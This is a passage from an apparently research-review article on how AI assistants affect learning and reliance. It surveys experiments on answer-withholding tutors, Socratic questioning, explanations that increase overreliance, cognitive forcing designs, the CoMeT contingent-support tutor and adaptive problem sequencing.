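Many qualities of a good letter are visible on the page, so someone who sees short sentences and a clear list can use them in the next letter. But a final answer in mathematics or programming doesn't reveal the procedure behind it, as Lira and colleagues point out. If the assistant tells the analyst that a price cut took away $110, she can't tell from the number which quantity to hold fixed, though a full solution might show her. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which worked mathematics solutions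 written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent without help.

Lira's participants also had good reason to study the rewrite. They knew they would take a test without AI, and a good result earned them money. The Turkish students, by contrast, could improve their grades by copying.

The real benefit may be smaller than 0.38 standard deviations. GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool followed, so some of the gain could come from imitating the tool's style. When people chose which of two letters was more likely to win an interview, they picked tool users' letters 54 percent of the time and the letters of people who had practised alone 50 percent of the time. In another of the experiments, the AI tool beat feedback from professional editors by 0.20 standard deviations on GPT-4o's ratings, but human judges saw no difference.

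### Using AI freely to study a subject

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, imposed even fewer limits. They asked 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words, all within 35 minutes. A randomly chosen group could use AI for anything, including writing the essay, and about two thirds of them did. The others could use the web and the library, but not AI.

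Both groups then took a test without any resources. The AI group answered about 63 percent of the questions correctly and the other group 56 percent, a gap of 0.27 standard deviations. On a different, unannounced test a week later, the AI group scored about 55 percent and the other group just under 50, again a gap of 0.27 standard deviations.

Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to a third of the immediate gain. In the second session, all the students wrote a new essay without AI. Those who had AI before scored higher on style and relevance, but the difference in overall quality could easily be due to chance.

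This result differs greatly from the one in Turkey, even though ChatGPT could do the students' work in both experiments. At Middlebury, it could write the essay, but the test covered the subject. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, so they handed over some of the drafting but kept doing the work that the test measured. Missing one session of drafting practice would hardly damage a college student's writing, but having AI write every essay for a year might.

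How students used the AI may also have mattered. The researchers used an AI model to classify the chat logs and found that about half of the AI users mainly asked for help understanding or improving their own work, while about a third had the AI do the work for them. A week later, the first group's essays were 0.22 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, and the second group's were 0.02 better. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, and students chose how to use the AI, so this is weak evidence that asking for explanations caused the better essays.

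Students in the bottom quarter by college grades or admission test scores gained the least, about 0.05 standard deviations, while gains in the upper quarters reached 0.40. Letting students choose their own help may therefore widen existing gaps between them.

Contractor and Reyes combined estimates from 13 randomized experiments and found that AI improved learning by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. Some estimates showed losses, often in experiments where the AI could do the practice for the learner.

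### Asking questions without giving answers

A rule against giving answers doesn't settle how an assistant should respond when someone asks for one. It could explain, or it could reply with a question, a method often called Socratic. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a study of 132 students in an introductory programming course. All the assistants withheld complete code. The "direct" ones gave brief explanations, while the Socratic ones only asked guiding questions. Half the versions had access to the problem and the student's code, and the other half only to the conversation.

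The students fixed two faulty programs and wrote a third. Afterwards, they had to identify and explain one of the errors again.

| Assistant | Students who fully explained the error | Rating for help with the tasks (out of 5) | Messages per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, sees the code | 67% | 4.27 | 4.1 |
| Direct, sees only the chat | 61% | 4.16 | 4.7 |
| Socratic, sees only the chat | 50% | 4.12 | 11.1 |
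| Socratic, sees the code | 48% | 3.53 | 5.1 |

The differences in understanding were not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that direct explanations taught more, but it gives no sign that questions did. The low rating for the Socratic assistant that could see the code was significant, and one of its users called it "super rigid". Overall, 15 percent of the students turned to another chatbot during the experiment, usually because they found the guidance inadequate. If an employer blocks access to finished analyses, an analyst may likewise get them elsewhere.

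Questions can still work well. *Research Notes*, a Stanford summary of tutoring research, describes a trial of LearnLM, a Google teaching model that relied heavily on guiding questions. Students who used it succeeded on 66 percent of later, harder topics, compared with 61 percent for students with human tutors and 56 percent for students who got fixed hints. But human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before students saw them, and the trial did not compare questions with direct explanations.

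The value of a question may also depend on how long someone has been stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore et al., 2026) covers 1,260 sessions with a chemistry tutor. When a prepared question had failed to help, students recovered in 28.1 percent of cases after the tutor repeated it and in 39.8 percent after the tutor addressed their mistake. The tutor may have addressed mistakes when they were easier to fix, but the pattern is plausible because someone who could not answer a question the first time has little to gain from hearing it again.

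### Explanations that people don't use

Even an explanation teaches little if people skim it for the answer. Students on ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics, can ask for a step-by-step explanation or just the answer. In *Would a Short Explanation Immediately Help?*, Zhang, Worden and colleagues analysed the records of 7,179 students who had got the same proportions problem wrong. Of these, 3,659 asked only for the answer and 821 only for the explanation.

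After the researchers adjusted for earlier performance, the two groups were equally likely to solve the next problem, with an uncertainty of two or three percentage points either way, so a large immediate benefit from the explanation is unlikely. Students who had asked for an explanation were about 18 points less likely to solve the next problem than those who had asked for no help. This gap is probably due more to differences in who needed help than to any harm from the explanation, because students who can spot their own mistake have less reason to ask.

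Among students who saw the explanation, those who spent more time on the problem after their first attempt did about five points better than students who saw only the answer. But Zhang and colleagues compared these more patient students with everyone who had asked for the answer, including those in a hurry, so patience alone could account for the gap.

A chatbot might get people to engage with an explanation by discussing it with them. *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 students working on an electric field problem. One group had a chatbot that took them through a worked example and answered questions, another had the same example as a document, and a third had only the lecture notes. All three groups improved, with no significant difference between them.

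For a later homework assignment, students could use a chatbot, a written worked example, both or neither. In each original group, between 62 and 71 percent of students reported using only the written example, and at most 8 percent used only the chatbot. Only 46 students took part in this stage, and the chatbot ran on a fairly small model. Still, the results show that people do not always prefer a conversation when they are free to choose, perhaps because a document is quicker to read.

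### Which options to leave open

None of these experiments used a yoked design, so they can't show whether choosing itself matters. They do suggest which options are risky to offer, and this depends on what the person needs to learn.

| What the person needs to learn | Help that can stay open | Help to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and ideas about a subject | Questions and explanations at any time | Finished essays, if writing is also a skill to learn |
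| A product whose qualities are visible, such as a letter | Finished examples | Little, if the person has a reason to study the example |
| A procedure, such as solving equations or separating price from volume | Alerts, hints about method, explanations and worked examples of other problems | The finished answer to the current exercise |
| Nothing, because only the result matters | Everything | Nothing |

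The case for restricting answers is strongest for procedures, where the Turkish trial supports it and the chess results are consistent with it. The evidence that the other options are safe is weaker. Alerts worked well in the chess experiment, but only when the system chose when to give them. The tutor in Turkey combined hints with checks on students' work, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

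The analyst may have tasks from several rows on the same afternoon. She could let the assistant draft the memo that goes with her report and learn from its layout, but still work out the effect of the price cut herself. A single on/off setting for finished answers would be wrong for at least one of these tasks.

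## Asking for explanations when checking AI advice

Suppose the assistant does part of the analyst's work and reports that the price cut reduced revenue by $110. She still has to decide whether to accept that answer. She is not trying to learn the method this afternoon, so she only needs to accept the answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. She could ask for an explanation to check it, but in many experiments explanations have made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

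### Two ways to misjudge advice

Appropriate reliance means avoiding both overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice), but reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose an assistant gets 90 analyses right and 10 wrong, and a warning label makes the analyst more suspicious of all of them. If she catches 4 more of the wrong analyses but replaces 9 of the right ones with her own mistakes, her work will contain more errors overall.

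Whether people more often follow bad AI advice or ignore good advice depends on the setting. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which biased AI predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations did not prevent the harm. It also cites studies of systems that offer a second opinion, where people more often went wrong by ignoring good advice.

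### Why explanations can make wrong answers convincing

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants submitted a language model's answer more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct. Explanations also made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, participants answered correctly only 17.2 percent of the time.

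*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as reliance on right ones, so people followed the AI more without becoming more accurate. They also took longer to decide.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased average appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

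Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggested that examining every explanation takes effort, so people form a general impression of the AI's competence and treat the presence of an explanation as evidence of it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) fits this account. People who agreed with a model's answer tended to trust it even when its reasoning contained a mistake, and those who trusted it more noticed fewer mistakes. This is a correlation, so missing a mistake could also have kept their trust high.

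### When an explanation makes checking easier

An explanation can change both how long an answer takes to check and how likely the user thinks it is to be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the analyst expects 5 percent of the assistant's analyses to contain an error, and that each error she misses loses her an hour later. Accepting an analysis unchecked loses her 3 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. Checking by redoing the analysis would take 10 minutes, so she accepts it unchecked.

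Suppose the assistant shows that ten extra units at $10 added $100 and that a $1 cut on 110 units took away $110. She can check both multiplications in a minute, so she does. A fluent paragraph about pressure on prices would still leave her with the full ten-minute check. If it also convinced her that only 1 percent of analyses were wrong, the average time she expected to lose by accepting one unchecked would fall to 36 seconds, and she would skip even the one-minute check.

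Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account's claim about effort. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance in their five studies, with 731 people in all, only when checking an answer took less effort than doing the task. The article also describes an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when shown part of a solution than when shown no explanation, and fewest when shown the complete solution. The longer explanation was more useful, perhaps because it left people fewer steps to reconstruct.

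*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a case in which explanations made people less likely to reject correct advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. People answered questions from the American law school admission test with advice from a model that was right 60 percent of the time. When they saw only the model's answer, they agreed with correct advice 62.5 percent of the time and answered correctly despite wrong advice 27.5 percent of the time. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2 and 47.5 percent, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 percent. Such questions contain all the information needed to answer them, so readers can check an explanation against the text. That can't be the whole reason for the improvement, because expert explanations of the same questions raised accuracy only to 55.5 percent.

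The layout of an explanation also affects how easy it is to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. Some read the solutions as ordinary text, while others used interactive versions that colour-coded the quantities and let them follow the reasoning at their own pace. Readers of ordinary text succeeded 73.5 percent of the time and took about 65 seconds per problem. The best interactive version, a diagram of the steps, raised success to 85.6 percent and cut the time to 58 seconds. But Zhou and colleagues had told everyone to look for errors and had put one in most of the solutions, whereas an analyst with a deadline might never open the diagram.

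People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, people could open the two documents behind the verdict, then use the verdict or call for more research. Among those who saw no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

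Reading fewer documents did no measurable harm. People used wrong verdicts 35.5 percent of the time with no explanation, 39.5 percent with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1 percent with an explanation of the uncertainty, and these differences could be due to chance. It therefore seems reasonable to show a short explanation first and keep the evidence one click away. But it may matter how easy the evidence is to reach. Warren and colleagues note that when earlier systems linked to outside pages, only 10 to 28 percent of people followed the links.

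### Making people think before they accept advice

If people do not examine explanations, a designer can try to make them think first. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose, and researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended what to replace and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. The researchers compared them with people who used one of three forcing designs:

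- On request: the advice appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- After a delay: the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- After a first answer: the person made a choice alone, then saw the advice and could change it.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
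| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64 to 48 percent, but they undid less than half of the damage from wrong advice. They did not improve accuracy over all the meals, and the AI was right on three quarters of them, which suggests that people with a forcing design did slightly worse when the advice was good, at about 67 percent accuracy compared with 72.

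People found the forcing designs more complex than immediate advice, rating them 2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, but those differences could be due to chance. The average ratings therefore support a weaker claim than the article's abstract, which says that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The stronger evidence is that liking and trusting the AI more correlated with doing worse when it was wrong.

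Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard, and concluded that forcing mainly helped people who scored high on it. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised high scorers' success at finding the right ingredient from 8 to 29 percent, but low scorers improved almost as much, from 9 to 26 percent. The groups differed more on the complete task, which included choosing the best substitute. High scorers improved from 2 to 11 percent and low scorers from 3 to 6 percent. Only the high scorers' improvement was statistically significant, which is weak evidence that forcing helped them more than it helped low scorers.

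The researchers found no significant differences among the three forcing designs and reported their results together. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the button worked by itself, which often makes it a poor source for claims about advice on request.

### Answering first and asking for advice

Later experiments give more support to having users answer before they see advice than to having them ask for it. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers in China to judge classroom situations before or after they saw a recommendation drafted with GPT-4. For each situation, they picked a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half the recommendations contained a deliberate error, such as assuming that a quiet student was not engaged.

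Judging before seeing the advice protected teachers when the advice was misleading. Teachers who judged first chose the right plan and reason 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 percent for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2 and 66.2 percent, which is no clear difference.

The benefit of judging first depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Yan's experiment it was wrong half the time, and judging first raised average accuracy by about 7.6 points. If the same differences held for an AI that was wrong 5 percent of the time, the 16.2 points gained on bad advice and the 1 point lost on good advice would almost exactly cancel out. The reason to judge first would then be to catch the errors that would do serious harm if missed.

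*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on request separately. Its 80 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI, an image-recognition system rather than a language model, was right 92.5 percent of the time. Its answer appeared automatically for half of the pairs, and participants could press a key to request it for the other half.

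They requested the AI's answer for 26.5 percent of those pairs and were about as accurate overall as with automatic advice. They were more likely to follow an answer they had requested than one that appeared automatically. When they didn't request an answer, they avoided the AI's mistakes but missed some of its correct answers. People presumably asked about the pairs they found hardest, which may explain why they deferred to the answer.

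In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people answer first and showed them the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. People accepted wrong advice in 0.9 percent of decisions, compared with 2.1 percent when advice appeared automatically, and they also rejected correct advice less often. But in a further 1.9 percent of decisions, they had made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared to make them reconsider. Overall accuracy was again about the same.

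Choosing among explanations can make overreliance worse. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the advice. Others could use a dashboard or a chat to explore several kinds of explanation, such as which facts had mattered most or what would have changed the result.

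| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chat with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct overall | 62% | 65% | 63% |
| Average length of the session | 22 minutes | 34 minutes | 62 minutes |

People who chatted with the language model spent almost three times as long as those who saw only the advice. They were no more accurate, and they gave up far more of their correct answers. He and colleagues suspect that exploring explanations gave them an illusion of understanding the system. The chat designs made people view at least two explanations, so the experiment mainly tested letting people choose which explanations they saw. The experiment also shows that committing to an answer first does little to stop people from giving up correct answers if a persuasive conversation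 follows.

Forcing people to think about a particular question may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, some of the 214 participants had to answer short questions about an AI's plan before reviewing the draft it produced, while a control group got none. Questions about the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel harder. But people found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed, so their preferences were a poor guide to which questions worked. However, *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations.

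### How much protection expertise gives

An experienced analyst might seem less likely to accept a bad answer. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 lay people. Both groups judged whether messages praising a student were effective. An effective message had to recognise specific effort, not just say "good job". A system based on GPT-4 labelled each message and sometimes gave written reasons. The researchers chose the messages so that 80 percent of the labels were right.

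| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct with labels | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accepted a wrong label | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Accepted a wrong label with written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Rejected a correct label | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Rejected a correct label with written reasons | 15.6% | 11.5% |

Tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than lay people but rejected more correct ones. Because most labels were correct, the lay people did better overall by following them. If these error rates stayed the same, the tutors would do better only if the AI was right less than about 57 percent of the time. Written reasons made both groups more likely to accept a label, whether it was right or wrong. The reasons did not clearly improve accuracy, and they increased the time per message from about 6 or 7 seconds to 10 or 12.

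The rates of accepting wrong labels overstate the AI's influence. Even without labels, both groups made the same mistake as the AI on slightly more than half of these messages, probably because the messages were hard to judge. The wrong labels raised that rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay people.

This was a weak test of expertise, because the tutors were no better than the lay people at judging praise when neither had AI help. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and their training may have given them more confidence than skill at this task.

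*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a stronger test, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 percent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and the most experienced 45.5 percent. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

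Language models can mislead experts too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which wrong advice from a language model biased physicians' diagnoses.

### Why the same button can prevent errors and weaken skill

A request button was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but chess students with a help button learned less over twelve weeks. These results are compatible because the buttons changed the amount of help in opposite directions. People in the meal experiment would otherwise have seen the advice immediately, so the button could only reduce how much they saw. The chess students would otherwise have seen the best move only after choosing one, so the button gave them answers they would have had to work out themselves.

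The same could happen to the analyst. If her employer now shows a finished analysis beside every spreadsheet, putting it behind a button will sometimes lead her to study the figures first. But if the employer now gives trainees only alerts, adding a button that shows a finished analysis will let her skip work she used to do.

The experiments also measured different outcomes. The meal experiment tested whether people accepted wrong advice during a single session, while the chess experiment tested how well people played without help weeks later. A button could help users reject wrong advice and still leave them worse at working without help. The analyst might reject a bad answer today because she had to stop and think before requesting it, but she might also request answers more often each month and so get less practice.

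Having users answer first is more promising for both purposes. The chess students without a button had to commit to a move first, and the trainee teachers who judged first had to commit to a plan. If the analyst writes down her own estimate of the price effect before she opens the assistant's, she gets some practice and has a figure to compare with the assistant's.

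## Systems that raise and reduce help for the user

An assistant can give an analyst more help when she fails and less when she succeeds. Education researchers call this contingent support, and they call the reduction fading. If an assistant instead answers every request, the analyst has to know when she needs help. One that always withholds finished analyses does so whether she is one step from the answer or completely lost.

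The idea of raising and reducing help comes from human tutoring, where a tutor can watch a child try the next step and see whether it works. A program has to infer success from what the user types. Even in classrooms, the benefit is not guaranteed. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highly contingent support improved achievement only when students got help infrequently.

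### How the CoMeT tutor sets the level of help

Hou's team built a programming tutor called CoMeT that follows an explicit rule for raising and reducing help. Before a task begins, the researchers list its decision points, which are choices the program depends on but the learner has to settle. CoMeT then keeps track of which decisions are still open and how much help it is giving. After each message from the learner, it updates both:

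- If the learner has settled a decision, CoMeT removes it from the open set.
- If the learner made use of the last round of help, the level returns to 1.
- If CoMeT gave help and the learner did not use it, the level rises by one.
- If the learner asks something CoMeT can simply answer, it answers and the level stays the same.

CoMeT removes the decisions settled by the latest message, *c*, from the set of open decisions, *U*. The help level, *r*, resets to 1 after a success and rises by 1 after a failure. Once *r* exceeds 3, CoMeT makes the decision itself. Keeping *U* and *r* separate lets CoMeT reduce help for someone who is making progress on a decision but has not settled it yet.

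One task is to write a bus fare calculator. An adult pays $1.40, peak travel adds $0.30, and a stored-value card takes $0.20 off the final fare. Suppose a learner asks CoMeT to write the program but hasn't decided whether the surcharge applies before or after the discount. The right-hand column below shows what CoMeT might do.

| Level | Kind of help | In the bus fare task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the decision and point to where the answer lies | Ask which adjustment comes first and point to the words "final fare" |
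| 2 | Ask again with a specific hint | Suggest working out an adult's peak fare with a card both ways |
| 3 | Solve a smaller problem with the same structure, then ask the learner to apply it | Show that a $2 delivery charge and a $1 voucher turn a $10 order into $11 in either order |
| After 3 | Concede the decision and write that part | Take the discount off last, because the task says "final fare" |

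If the learner replies at level 2 that the fare is $1.50 both ways, CoMeT removes that decision from the set and returns to level 1. It might then ask whether exactly 9:00 counts as peak time. If the learner makes no progress after three rounds, CoMeT concedes only the decision about the discount and leaves the others open. Learners can't restart the count by changing how they ask, so someone who asks for help twice and then types "just write it" is on the third round. The article describes three rounds, although some prompts in its appendix allow only two.

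The order makes no difference in this task, because adding 30 cents and subtracting 20 gives the same result either way. Hou and colleagues point out that it could matter if fares were not allowed to go below zero, but the lowest possible fare is $0.40, so that rule would have no effect. If the discount were 10 percent instead of 20 cents, the learner's choice would matter, because an adult would pay $1.53 with the surcharge first and $1.56 with the discount first. CoMeT can therefore use three rounds on a choice that doesn't affect the result if the people who prepared the task picked the wrong decisions.

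### Leaving the decisions to the learner

Hou and colleagues call their principle "preserved metacognitive demand". The tutor varies how much of the work it does, but not what the learner must decide and judge. It may write a whole program, as long as it first asks the learner about the decisions the program depends on. A guardrail, by contrast, applies no matter what the learner has already worked out.

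When the analyst explains the $10 fall in revenue, she has to decide whether to count the ten extra units at the old price or the new one. An assistant that followed this principle would ask her to choose, then do the arithmetic itself. She would practice choosing a method but not carrying it out. This works well if she needs to judge methods, but poorly if she still can't do the calculation herself.

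### Comparing three tutors

Hou's team compared CoMeT with two other tutors that ran on the same language model, one that answered questions and wrote code on request and one that only asked questions. Each of 131 adults completed three Python tasks, one with each tutor, and the researchers varied the order of the tutors.

| | Answering tutor | CoMeT | Question-only tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort learners reported (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.44 | 3.34 |
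| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to write something | 51.1% | 50.4% | 23.7% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work in the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| Lines of code the tutor wrote per session | 15.4 | 25.3 | 4.5 |
| Messages from the learner per session | 5.0 | 16.8 | 14.0 |
| Sessions in which the tutor gave up the full answer | 59.5% | 6.1% | 16.0% |

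Learners reported more effort with CoMeT than with the answering tutor, and about as much as with the question-only tutor. They found CoMeT less frustrating than the question-only tutor. But when asked which of the three was most frustrating, 40 people chose CoMeT and 40 chose the question-only tutor, so the evidence that CoMeT is less frustrating is mixed.

CoMeT delivered work more often than the answering tutor, even though the answering tutor never refused. One likely reason is that learners exchanged more than three times as many messages with CoMeT, which gave it more chances to write something. It wrote about 1.5 lines of code per learner message, compared with about 3 for the answering tutor.

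A safety rule released the full answer in one in sixteen CoMeT sessions, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor. The rule applied when learners said they were giving up or had been stuck for too long. These figures exclude programs that CoMeT wrote after going through the decisions in them. CoMeT wrote an average of 0.89 complete programs per session in the chat, about as many as the answering tutor (0.84) and far more than the question-only tutor (0.19). Few learners therefore had to give up to get help from CoMeT, but many still received a finished program.

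Hou and colleagues did not measure what people could do later without a tutor. Everyone in the analysis had passed all three tasks in one sitting, with help available throughout. The researchers say their design is least able to show whether contingent support affects retention, and they propose studying this in a course with a delayed test. The analysis also leaves out 31 of the 162 people who started, nearly all because they did not finish, so the frustration ratings are too low if the most frustrated people quit.

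More effort during practice may not lead to better results later. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined whether the amount of scaffolding in students' conversations with a general-purpose assistant predicted their scores on three exams without AI. After the researchers accounted for earlier achievement and how students used the assistant, scaffolding explained only another one or two percent of the variation in scores, which could easily be due to chance. However, most of the assistant's replies gave a lot of help, so the study was unlikely to detect the effect of giving less.

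### Recognising success in a chat

CoMeT can reduce help at the right time only if it recognises when a learner has succeeded. It first compares the message and the learner's work with patterns that the researchers wrote for each decision. If the patterns don't give a clear answer, a language model judges whether the learner has resolved the difficulty. If the model's judgment is also unclear, CoMeT treats a long message as a sign of progress.

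Learners often made no progress after a question. They resolved the difficulty in their next message 37.0 percent of the time after the first round of help, 27.5 percent after the second and 21.8 percent after the third. If those rates applied to every difficulty, CoMeT would make about 36 percent of the decisions itself.

The researchers examined 515 occasions on which CoMeT had reduced help. In only 282 of them had the learner answered its question. In the others, the learner had most often pasted in a plan or program. To see whether CoMeT had reduced help too soon, Hou and colleagues checked how many of the decisions still open at that point it later had to concede:

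- After the learner had explained a decision in full, it conceded 30.3 percent.
- After the learner had only said that everything was fine, it conceded 20.4 percent.
- After the learner had written about a different decision, it conceded 65.0 percent.

The last two figures come from only 49 and 20 open decisions. Across all messages, CoMeT later conceded 28.8 percent of open decisions when the learner had addressed the right one and 40.3 percent otherwise. The relevance of a message was therefore a better sign of progress than its length, and a future version should probably stop relying on length.

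When a learner makes a decision without CoMeT making it for them, that is weak evidence that they understand it. Someone who types "it's fine" may have guessed correctly. A learner can also get CoMeT to make the decision by typing "I don't know" three times, much as students using Cognitive Tutors clicked through the hints to reach the last one.

### Finding useful difficulty while driving

CoMeT depends on people to decide in advance where learners should think for themselves. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to find those places automatically. They developed the method for tasks such as driving, where a person and a computer can steer at the same time.

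The method estimates how well a learner would do from a given situation with and without help. The difference is the situation's "learnability". The invented scores below, out of 100, illustrate this.

| Situation | Expected score with help | Expected score alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| Sharp bend | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| Car already spinning off the track | 20 | 15 | 5 |

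The straight road is too easy to teach much, and the learner can't yet do anything about the spin. The bend is hard but manageable with help. The system compares several possible paths, gives equal weight to learnability and performance, and steers the learner toward the best one. It also gives up some control where learnability is high. If the computer normally has 80 percent of the control and a bend has a learnability of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the computer's share falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2, so the learner does most of the steering.

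Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners landing a spacecraft. Learners that practised with it later landed more successfully on their own than those that had practised with other kinds of help or none. The researchers then ran two driving-simulator experiments with about ten people in each group.

In the racing experiment, people drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. Those who practised with Proximal State Nudging improved their lap times about five times as much as those who practised with ordinary blended steering, in which the computer always had 80 percent of the control. But people who practised alone improved most. Nudging led to smoother driving that was closer to an expert's, and to about half as many collisions during practice as driving alone.

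In the parking experiment, people who practised with nudging improved more than the other two groups. The differences were clearest when they parked from an angle they had not practised, where they improved over seven times as much as people with blended steering. That ratio may sound more impressive than it is, because the blended-steering group hardly improved. The experiment took about an hour, so it does not show whether the skill lasted.

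In both driving experiments, the researchers estimated learnability beforehand from other novices' driving and kept those estimates fixed, so neither experiment tested whether the system could follow one person's progress.

The method would also need a change before it could guide a capable AI assistant. A situation far beyond the learner's ability gets a low score only if the learner would still fail with help. An assistant that can finish any analysis would make the biggest difference on the problems the analyst understands least, so those problems would score as the most useful for practice. Comparing her work alone with her work after a hint would be better.

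### Adjusting the problems

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on unassisted skill, although its system adjusted the difficulty of the problems instead of the amount of help. Its analysis covers 770 high school students in Taipei who took a five-month Python course. Everyone had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until students had made a substantial effort. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, the system chose each problem from four levels of difficulty.

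The system estimated how much each student knew at the start of a topic, how fast they were learning and how far they could get. It updated these estimates using the quality of the student's conversations with the chatbot and the number of serious attempts at each problem. Right and wrong answers alone would have provided little information, because beginners often fail on their first try over a typing mistake.

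On a written exam without AI, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Further analysis suggested that they gained mainly because they were more engaged. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the students had chosen the difficulty themselves.

### Letting the user choose from a shortlist

A system can also share control with the user by narrowing the options and leaving the final choice to them. Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer tested shared control in *Selecting Learning Tasks* (2008) with 55 health sciences students learning about diet and body weight.

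After each task, the program subtracted the student's reported effort from their performance score. A performance of 5 and an effort of 2 gave 3, so the next task came with three levels less support, while a result of −3 would raise support by three levels. The five levels of support ran from a fully explained solution to a problem with no help, and students had to solve an unsupported problem before moving on to harder material.

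Some students got tasks that matched their own results, while others got the sequence that the program had prepared for a partner. A week later, the first group answered 13.6 of 17 test questions correctly and the second group 12.0. The difference was large but only just reached statistical significance. The first group had also trained for about 130 minutes, compared with 87 for the second. The researchers adjusted for training time, but the extra practice could still explain some of the gain.

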